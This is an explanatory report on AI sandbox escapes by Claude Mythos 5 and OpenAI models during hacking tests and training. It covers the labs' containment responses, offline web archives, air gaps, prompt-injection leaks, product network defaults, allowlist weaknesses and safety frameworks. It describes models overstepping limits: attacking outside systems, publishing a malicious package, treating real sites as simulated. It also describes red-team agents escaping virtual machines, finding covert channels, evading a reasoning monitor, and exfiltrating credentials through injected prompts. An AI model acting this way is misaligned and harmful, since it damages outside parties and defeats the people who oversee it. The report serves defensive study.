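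The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate could greatly understate how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can. Anthropic had selected transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and many of those runs may have had no working connection.

In OpenAI's July incident, the sandbox was closed, but its software had a vulnerability that nobody knew about, so engineers could have checked every setting and found nothing wrong. The September error was in the settings, but a simple connection test might still have missed it. The model first tried to reach search engines directly and failed, as an engineer testing the connection would have, and it found the remaining route only because it kept looking.

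AISI deliberately allowed live internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute wanted agents to be able to download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a secret. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. OpenAI's account mentions 19 separate events. Two involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. Comparing how likely each model was to take such actions would require the number of runs per model.

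The limit in AISI's test was an instruction, like the advice on suitable roads in Tesla's manual. Blocking the internet would have enforced the limit but made the test less realistic. An allowlist of download sites might have been a reasonable compromise, although a human attacker isn't restricted to such a list, and each permitted site adds another service that could have a flaw.

### Anthropic's reliance on one layer

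Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, which was configuring the test environment correctly to isolate the model. The prompt set no explicit boundaries to fall back on if the configuration was wrong, nobody had verified that the sandbox was sealed, and no monitor could step in during the run. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

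The company now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to take these precautions:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
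- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are permitted.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes beyond what the prompt permits.

The escape test should ideally take place inside a second sandbox, in case the model gets out of the first. The test can also miss a way out if the model doesn't try hard enough to find it. A model that fails to escape in a short test might still succeed over many runs of the real evaluation, so Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length beforehand.

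Checking that a task has a solution affects containment as well as the quality of the test. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete it, and some of those lead outside the sandbox.

Anthropic wants the prompt to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that the model has no internet access is false if the environment is misconfigured. In the four incidents, such a false statement gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of a simulation.

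In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It changed its mind after studying the transcripts more closely. The researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

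Both explanations can be true, and newer models still need to be isolated. In a simulated copy of a misconfigured hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would act this way on the real internet.

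Anthropic also had difficulty finding out afterwards which tests had been open to the internet. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, and it found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Such a search can miss cases, especially when the model reviewing the transcripts belongs to the same family as the models being tested. METR is investigating independently under an initial eight-week agreement, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

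Anthropic also checked its own sandboxes. Its monitors found no recent internal evaluation in which a model broke through the sandbox software to reach outside systems. They did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. The company was still correcting these errors at the end of August.

### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI relies on isolation most heavily during training, because a model at that stage may not have completed its safety training. Its agents still have to learn to use the web, so the company built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of web pages it has copied, indexed and stored. Agents inside it have browsers, tools for operating a computer and environments for running code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. They can communicate only with authorised agents.

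In an offline environment, an agent can practise searching, following links, comparing pages and using applications without being able to damage a real website. Stored pages also make tests easier to repeat. On the live internet, a site may change or go down between two runs, and a developer then can't tell whether the agent got better or the task got easier.

Removing live internet access is most limiting for tasks in which the agent changes something on an outside service. A stored copy of an airline's page can't process a booking, and the last seat won't sell while the agent is filling in the form. Developers can simulate such a service, but the simulation will contain only the problems they thought of. News and prices in a stored copy also remain as they were on the day it was made. An agent trained only offline will therefore meet some situations for the first time after release, when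 its mistakes can affect real people.

OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". That may well be right for finding information, since a large archive closely resembles the web. It is less obvious for agents that buy things or manage accounts. Testing agents trained with and without live access on the same real tasks would show how much skill they lose by training offline.

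Gaps in the archive can also leave an agent with a task it can't complete. Suppose a task requires ten particular pages, and the archive holds 95% of the pages that tasks call for. If the gaps are random, the chance that all ten are present is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% coverage it is about 90%. An impossible task is the kind of situation in which agents start looking for other routes. The model that got out on 20 September did so after its search tool had failed to help. Developers can avoid most of these cases by writing tasks from pages already in the archive and confirming that each task has a solution there.

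### The connections that remain

OpenAI has not cut its research network off completely. It kept some outside connections for metrics (measurements of how a run is going), logging and authentication (verifying the identity of people and programs). Monitoring needs some of these connections, so a model could attack part of the system meant to catch an escape.

To find weaknesses, OpenAI had teams of agents, based on its models with the strongest hacking skills, attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave the agents code and configuration details, which an escaping model might not have. The agents' goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and passing messages between agents that were supposed to be separate.

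The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way to communicate with each other. One of the flaws was in Brotli, which many other programs use. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the makers of the affected software. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

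OpenAI's own summary is more reassuring, but qualified. The company says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. They may still have found routes that were hard to exploit, or that would set off an alarm. A route that sets off an alarm is tolerable only if someone stops the run soon afterward.

These attacks now form part of the safety cases that OpenAI uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. The evidence from them is strongest when the attacking agents are at least as capable as the model in training and have more information and time. It weakens as the model improves, because the model may surpass the agents that tested its sandbox. It also weakens when people change the environment, and InfoCom reports that thousands of researchers build, modify and test these environments. OpenAI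 has reserved computing power to run the attacks continuously, which partly addresses both problems.

OpenAI says it will continue to train without the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that the company has not explained what those safeguards would be. Without a stated condition, outsiders can't judge whether a later decision to reconnect is based on better evidence or on commercial pressure.

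### From alert to stop

On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the model's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The alert on 20 September came in half the target time. If it belonged to the most serious class, however, the stop took more than twice the hour allowed for both steps.

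An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 90 actions in 15 minutes and 900 in two and a half hours. In this incident the model mostly asked a chatbot for help, but a model attacking an outside company could have done a lot of damage between the alert and the stop. OpenAI responded by adding blocks in two independent layers and said it would not resume training that model.

Anthropic has tried to remove the delay. It built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, to check for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't continue while the alert goes unread. However, every false alarm ends a legitimate run.

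Monitoring can still miss an incident. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the live classifiers reliably caught what the models had done. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A network block doesn't depend on that judgement, which is a good reason to keep it even when the monitoring is good.

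### Disconnecting the data centre physically

Many people ask why AI companies don't simply disconnect their models from the internet. According to InfoCom, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that nearly every post they made drew five to ten comments asking this. Engineers call a complete physical separation from outside networks an air gap.

The argument for an air gap is that a model can't use a software flaw to send data out if there is no physical connection to the outside. OpenAI's results strengthen this argument, because the company had kept only the outside connections it thought it needed, and its agents still found weaknesses in almost all of them. An air gap would have kept both of OpenAI's escapes from reaching the internet, even though nobody knew about the flaws beforehand.

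Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. Such a company would work more slowly than its competitors, and their models could still get out and attack other people's systems. An industry-wide rule would remove the competitive disadvantage, but every company would still bear the burden.

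The OpenAI engineer replied that training draws on many resources and tools, and that the public underestimates how complicated this makes isolation. The engineer nevertheless considered secure sandboxing a solvable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. In an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term that plays down the compromises involved, and said it preferred flexible network isolation that lets AI systems work offline. This criticism has some merit, since even an unplugged data centre needs new software and has to deliver results. If people carry these in and out on drives, the drives become a connection, though a much slower one that people can inspect.

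Adler's objection applies mainly to the strictest kind of air gap. Governments run classified networks that join many sites without connecting them to the internet, and an AI company could similarly link its offices to its data centres. Researchers would then not need to work in Iowa, but the computers they used for this work would still have to be offline, and staff would have to check everything that came in. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose such a network for a company's most sensitive research. The main drawback would probably be slower work, which is still serious for a company whose researchers change their training tasks all the time.

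A company could limit that downside by disconnecting only its riskiest work, such as training its strongest models and testing them for hacking with the safeguards off. OpenAI already varies its controls this way, applying the strictest to its Astra models and to hacking-related work.

An air gap at the developer's data centre would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the open connection was in a partner's test environment. Outside testers usually reach the model over a network, so a fully disconnected test would require them to work on the developer's premises or to receive a copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target.

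Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) give a formal argument in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that a sealed room could remove a very capable system's reason to seek power outside, as well as its means. Their imagined agent is shut in a room with a human operator and tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode. The door opens only after the episode ends, too late for anything the agent causes outside to affect that reward, so it gains nothing by, say, persuading the operator to do it a favour later. OpenAI's models did have a reason to look outside, since InfoCom reports that they broke into other systems in search of answers, and an answer could reach them before the task ended. The proof rests on strong assumptions. No information can enter or leave the room during an episode, and the agent must care about nothing beyond that episode. The agent must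 also consider the true explanation of how its reward arises. Any equally accurate explanation in which events outside the room affect the reward must need more computer memory, so that a penalty on memory use eventually rules it out. The result holds only in the long run, with no guarantee while the agent is still learning, and the idealised algorithm would need an impractical amount of computing. A data centre that exchanges logs and authentication messages with outside networks during a run does not meet even the requirement that the room be sealed.

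## AI agents with limited network access in everyday use

AI developers can cut their own test computers off from the internet, but many customers want an agent because it can use the internet. The agent reads their email, looks things up on websites and sends replies. Some of what it reads comes from strangers, who can hide instructions in the text, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same form and can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the stranger's.

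Developers train models to ignore instructions from the wrong people, but the training sometimes fails. Limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data still apply when the model follows those instructions.

### How a leak happens and what prevents it

Suppose the owner of a building firm asks an agent to compare a supplier's emailed quote with the firm's past contracts and send back a counter-offer. The agent can read the firm's private files, read text from outside and send data out. Somebody has added to the quote an instruction to send the payroll file to another address. If the agent obeys, the theft may not be apparent from the log because, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it shows only a successful, authorised action.

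This leak requires all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Ability removed | Why the payroll stays in the firm | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private files | The agent has no payroll data to send | The comparison with past contracts |
| Reading outside text | The hidden instruction never reaches the agent | The agent can't read the quote |
| Sending data out | The agent may obey, but it has no way to send the file | The owner has to send the reply |

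For this task, the owner loses least by sending the reply personally. The agent writes a draft, and the owner reads it before sending it, because it could contain payroll figures. A firm that wants its agent to answer suppliers overnight would lose much more if the agent could not send replies itself.

The firm can also restrict an ability without removing it. If it gives the agent the contracts but not the payroll, the agent can still do the whole task, and only the contracts could leak. *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, Dartmouth's advice to its staff and students, similarly recommends keeping financial records and passwords out of any folder the agent can open.

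Text written by an outsider can also reach an agent through its user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, testing the company's defences, tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but contained instructions to read the colleague's login details and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the details 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so Claude had no obvious reason to distrust them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have prevented the leak.

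When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in the cloud, a setup program first installs the software the task needs, using the network and any passwords the user has supplied. The system then removes the passwords and, by default, the internet connection before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This works well for programming, where an agent can often finish the job offline, but an agent that negotiates by email needs its connection throughout.

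Giving an agent web access and private files at different times can fail if information carries over between sessions. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction can end up in an agent's long-term memory or a saved file, where the agent reads it again whenever it starts. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private files, and follow the page's hidden instruction on Tuesday, when it does.

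### What current products limit by default

The table shows the defaults in the companies' documentation. The defaults for Codex, Copilot and Cursor date from April to June 2026, so they may have changed.

| Product | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | No internet access while the agent works | An allowlist or unrestricted access |
| Codex on the user's computer | No network access for commands; edits only in the project folder; web search from stored pages | Read-only mode or full access |
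| Claude Code in the cloud | An allowlist of software package services and other approved sites | The customer's own servers and network rules |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | The user must approve edits and most commands | A sandbox with file and network limits |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | A firewall with an allowlist | A custom allowlist or no firewall |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Internet access | An allowlist |
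| ChatGPT | Live web search, except in some regulated workspaces | Offline web search or Lockdown Mode, where available |

Coding agents can have strict defaults because much of their work happens inside one folder. On a user's computer, Codex edits files in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to change anything outside the folder or to run a command that uses the network. A few files inside the folder are read-only, including Codex's own settings, which the agent could otherwise change to loosen its limits for the next session. OpenAI says users can also stop Codex from reading particular files, such as those that hold passwords.

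When a cloud task needs the internet, users can restrict Codex to requests that fetch information and block those that post or change it, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. This limits how data can leave but doesn't prevent it, because every request sends some data to the other server. OpenAI applies similar rules when its own staff use Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

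Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has a looser default that gives its cloud agents internet access and lets them run every command without asking. If a hidden instruction fools the model, there is therefore no network block or human approval step to stop the agent from following it. Cursor's *Security & Network* acknowledges that attackers could trick an agent into uploading code to a malicious website. A team's administrator can set a stricter default, but members can override it with their own settings unless the company has an enterprise plan and locks the policy.

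A network limit may also cover only part of what an agent does. The firewall on GitHub's Copilot agent applies only to programs the agent starts from its command line, not to connected outside tools, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands but not the agent's file tools or connected services, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for fully unattended work. The company recommends running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files).

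Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. Anthropic chose a fixed boundary because most office workers can't judge whether a technical command is safe. However, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that Cowork's network limits don't apply to its web search and page-fetching tools. An administrator who sets only those limits therefore leaves the agent with some access to the web.

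### Offline web search in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains its newest models on stored web pages and offers customers a similar feature, offline web search, in which ChatGPT answers from pages that OpenAI has already copied and indexed. Live browsing sends requests to outside servers, and an attacker could use those requests to extract private data. OpenAI says that offline search sends no live requests outside its own network.

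Offline search is available in certain business, education, healthcare and government workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. Some regulated workspaces have it on by default. In others, an administrator or OpenAI has to turn it on, and users may not see a label showing whether it is active.

OpenAI lists several gaps:

- Pages may be missing or incomplete, especially on small sites and on sites that block automated copying or require a login.
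- Stored pages may be out of date, and OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by any deadline.
- Results may not show when OpenAI copied a page.
- A stored page can still contain false information or malicious instructions.
- Connected apps have their own settings, so offline search doesn't necessarily restrict them.

The missing dates make old pages harder to notice. If a hospital pharmacist asks whether a manufacturer has recalled a drug, ChatGPT could find a page from before the recall and answer no, without showing that the page was old. OpenAI recommends live search or documents supplied by the user when the information must be current. For background on how the drug works, a page from last month is usually good enough.

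Offline search closes only one route for sending data out. The model still reads text written by strangers and may have access to private files. If a connected app can send email, a hidden instruction in a stored page could cause the model to leak data through that app.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored pages. It switches off deep research, which writes long reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files, although users can still upload their own. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting as optional and not meant for everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judges that the setting removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful.

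Even Lockdown Mode has exceptions. It doesn't change network access in Codex, and administrators of company workspaces decide separately which apps remain available. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but requires them to recognise which chats are risky.

### Evidence on safety and usefulness

Claude Code originally asked the user before almost every change or command. In a sandbox, it works without asking unless it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

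Fewer requests could also make people safer. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests, and it says people become less attentive to each one as the number grows. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. But someone who has been approving requests all morning could easily miss a harmful one. The 16 requests that remain are also more likely to deserve attention, since each concerns something beyond the boundary.

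The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and customers who need more outside services would probably see more requests. It does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many tasks Claude completed.

Other figures measure how well the model resists attacks. On a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded in 5% to 6% of cases. The higher figure is more relevant to an agent that reads an inbox, because attackers can email it repeatedly for free. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It stops about 83% of the actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

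*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which VeriGuard, a system that checks an agent's actions against formal rules, reduced successful attacks to nearly zero without greatly reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. VeriGuard limits actions rather than network access, so a network block might reduce task completion more for an agent that needs many websites.

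Researchers could measure the effect of network limits by giving one agent the same tasks and the same attacks with the internet open, with an allowlist and with no connection. Without such a test, a firm can only roughly weigh the leaks a block might prevent against the tasks it would interrupt. Suppose a firm's agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, of which 50 need the live internet, and attackers have a 5% chance of causing a leak each month. Without a block, the firm can expect one leak every 20 months. Over that time, a block would keep the agent from doing 20 × 50 = 1,000 tasks, which staff would have to do some other way.

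The block is therefore worthwhile if a leak would harm the firm more than losing those 1,000 tasks. A leak probably would if the agent can read medical records, but not if it edits a public website. With an allowlist that permits 40 of the 50 internet tasks, the firm would lose 200 tasks per 20 months, though some chance of a leak would remain.

Isolation can also interfere with a customer's other defences. Companies often run security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export records of what the agent did afterwards, but they can't watch it live.

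### Why an allowlist permits more than it appears to

An allowlist usually checks where data is going, not what happens to it there. Many permitted services can store files, publish them or pass them on. If a permitted service can reach other places, the agent can reach them through it, even though they aren't on the list.

Programming agents need package services to download software, so most default allowlists include them. But public package services also accept uploads, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on one of them, PyPI. An administrator who allows such a site for downloads may also be allowing uploads.

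Anthropic learned from an outsider's report that private files could leave Cowork through a service that was on the allowlist because Cowork couldn't work without it. The virtual machine was not breached and the network filter applied its rule correctly, but the files still ended up with somebody else. Anthropic has since made the filter check whether a request belongs to the user's own session, and now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the service can do.

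Broad allowlist entries add to the risk by letting an agent reach services it doesn't need. Cursor tells customers to permit one exact storage address and warns against a wider entry that would cover every other customer's storage in the same region. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex has about 70 domains, and some belong to large companies that run many services under one name. The list saves users from working out what each project needs, but few will check what each site can be used for.

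A shorter list of allowed sites reduces the risk, as does allowing only downloads. A company can also keep its own copy of the packages it uses, so that the agent never contacts the public service. Someone then has to keep the copy up to date, and the agent has to wait whenever it needs a package that isn't there.

### SecODD: operating limits for cyber-defence agents

An allowlist limits only which destinations an agent can reach. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes broader operating limits, modelled on the operational design domain (ODD) for self-driving cars. The limits are for agents that defend a company's computers, for example by disconnecting a machine that seems to have a virus. A mistake by such an agent can shut down the service it is meant to protect.

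The limits have four parts:

| Part | Usually permitted | Usually forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines | Services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation | Maintenance and data migration |
| Data sensitivity | Public and internal data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Responses | Raising an alert, slowing traffic, disconnecting one machine | Cancelling everyone's login |

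The operating limits specify which of the 72 possible combinations of asset (three kinds), time (two kinds), sensitivity (three levels) and response (four options) are permitted. The permitted set can change with the situation. For example, the agent might be temporarily allowed to disconnect an important server if there are strong signs of ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for money.

Rules about combinations of actions would also help the building firm. They could let the agent read the payroll in one session and send email in another, but not both in the same session. An ordinary allowlist can't express that rule because it doesn't account for what the agent has already read.

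When the agent lacks up-to-date information about maintenance work, it switches to an advisory state in which it only makes proposals and a person decides. This fallback is useful only if somebody is there to read the proposals. An operator can also halt the agent completely through at least two independent channels.

Kang and colleagues also propose a score for the responsibility of the company that runs the agent when an action goes wrong:

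L = α × O + β × (1 − P) + γ × M

O is 1 if the action was outside the limits and 0 otherwise. P is the chance that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time. M is 1 if the company broke one of seven conditions, which include keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter and rehearsing how to undo the agent's actions. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. The score is meant to organise an investigation, not to calculate damages.

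The researchers applied the framework to two hypothetical cases. In the first, an agent mistakes a planned bulk migration of files for ransomware and disconnects a server that customers rely on. The action fails the check on operating limits, but the logs, human oversight and recovery plan pass. In the second, a clock error after maintenance makes valid login codes fail. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out the whole company, and people learn of it only afterwards. This action fails the checks on both operating limits and human oversight.

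The exercise shows how an investigator could use the framework, but the passes and failures follow from what the researchers assumed about each case. They did not take measurements from a working system, and they say the thresholds and weights still need to be calibrated on real operations. In the migration case, the framework would have prevented the mistake only if the agent had known about the migration. A company would have to connect the agent to its maintenance calendar and keep the calendar accurate.

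The boundaries between responses can also be unclear. Kang and colleagues list freezing a program's account on a critical system as a high-impact action, which requires stricter approval. Yet in the migration case, the agent freezes such an account on a critical server while in the state reserved for easily reversible actions.

### The three-layer design

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose three:

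1. Before the agent observes its surroundings, a check compares its plan with the user's request, the rules and ethical constraints.
2. Once the agent knows its surroundings, another check establishes whether they are within its ODD. It also sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before the next check.
3. During the action, fast controls keep each movement within safe bounds, for example with the barrier functions used to limit a reactor's heating.

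In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms before 15:00 and bring water where residents need it. The check on the plan would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The check on the surroundings removes one visit because the room is closed for a medical procedure, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. When a resident steps into the corridor, the fast controls stop the robot.

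If the three checks work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them work is at least:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This holds even if the checks tend to fail together. If each of the three checks works in 99% of tasks, all three work in at least 97%, so up to 30 tasks in 1,000 could be unsafe. Guaranteeing at most one unsafe task in 1,000 would require each check to fail no more than about once in 3,000 tasks. If developers also know how often each check works when the earlier ones have worked, they can multiply the three figures to get the exact probability that all three work.

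One objection is that a single program could collect all the information as it arrives. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain the same three stages, hidden inside it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds. The claim is now that safety requires checks at three different times, and the reason to build them separately is so that people can test and audit each one.

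Bensalem and colleagues present the design as an untested sketch, with estimated probabilities for the care robot. Nobody yet has a sound way to measure such probabilities for agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans. Developers would also have to measure them again whenever the model changed. The design doesn't address usefulness, since a check that blocked every action would count as perfectly safe.
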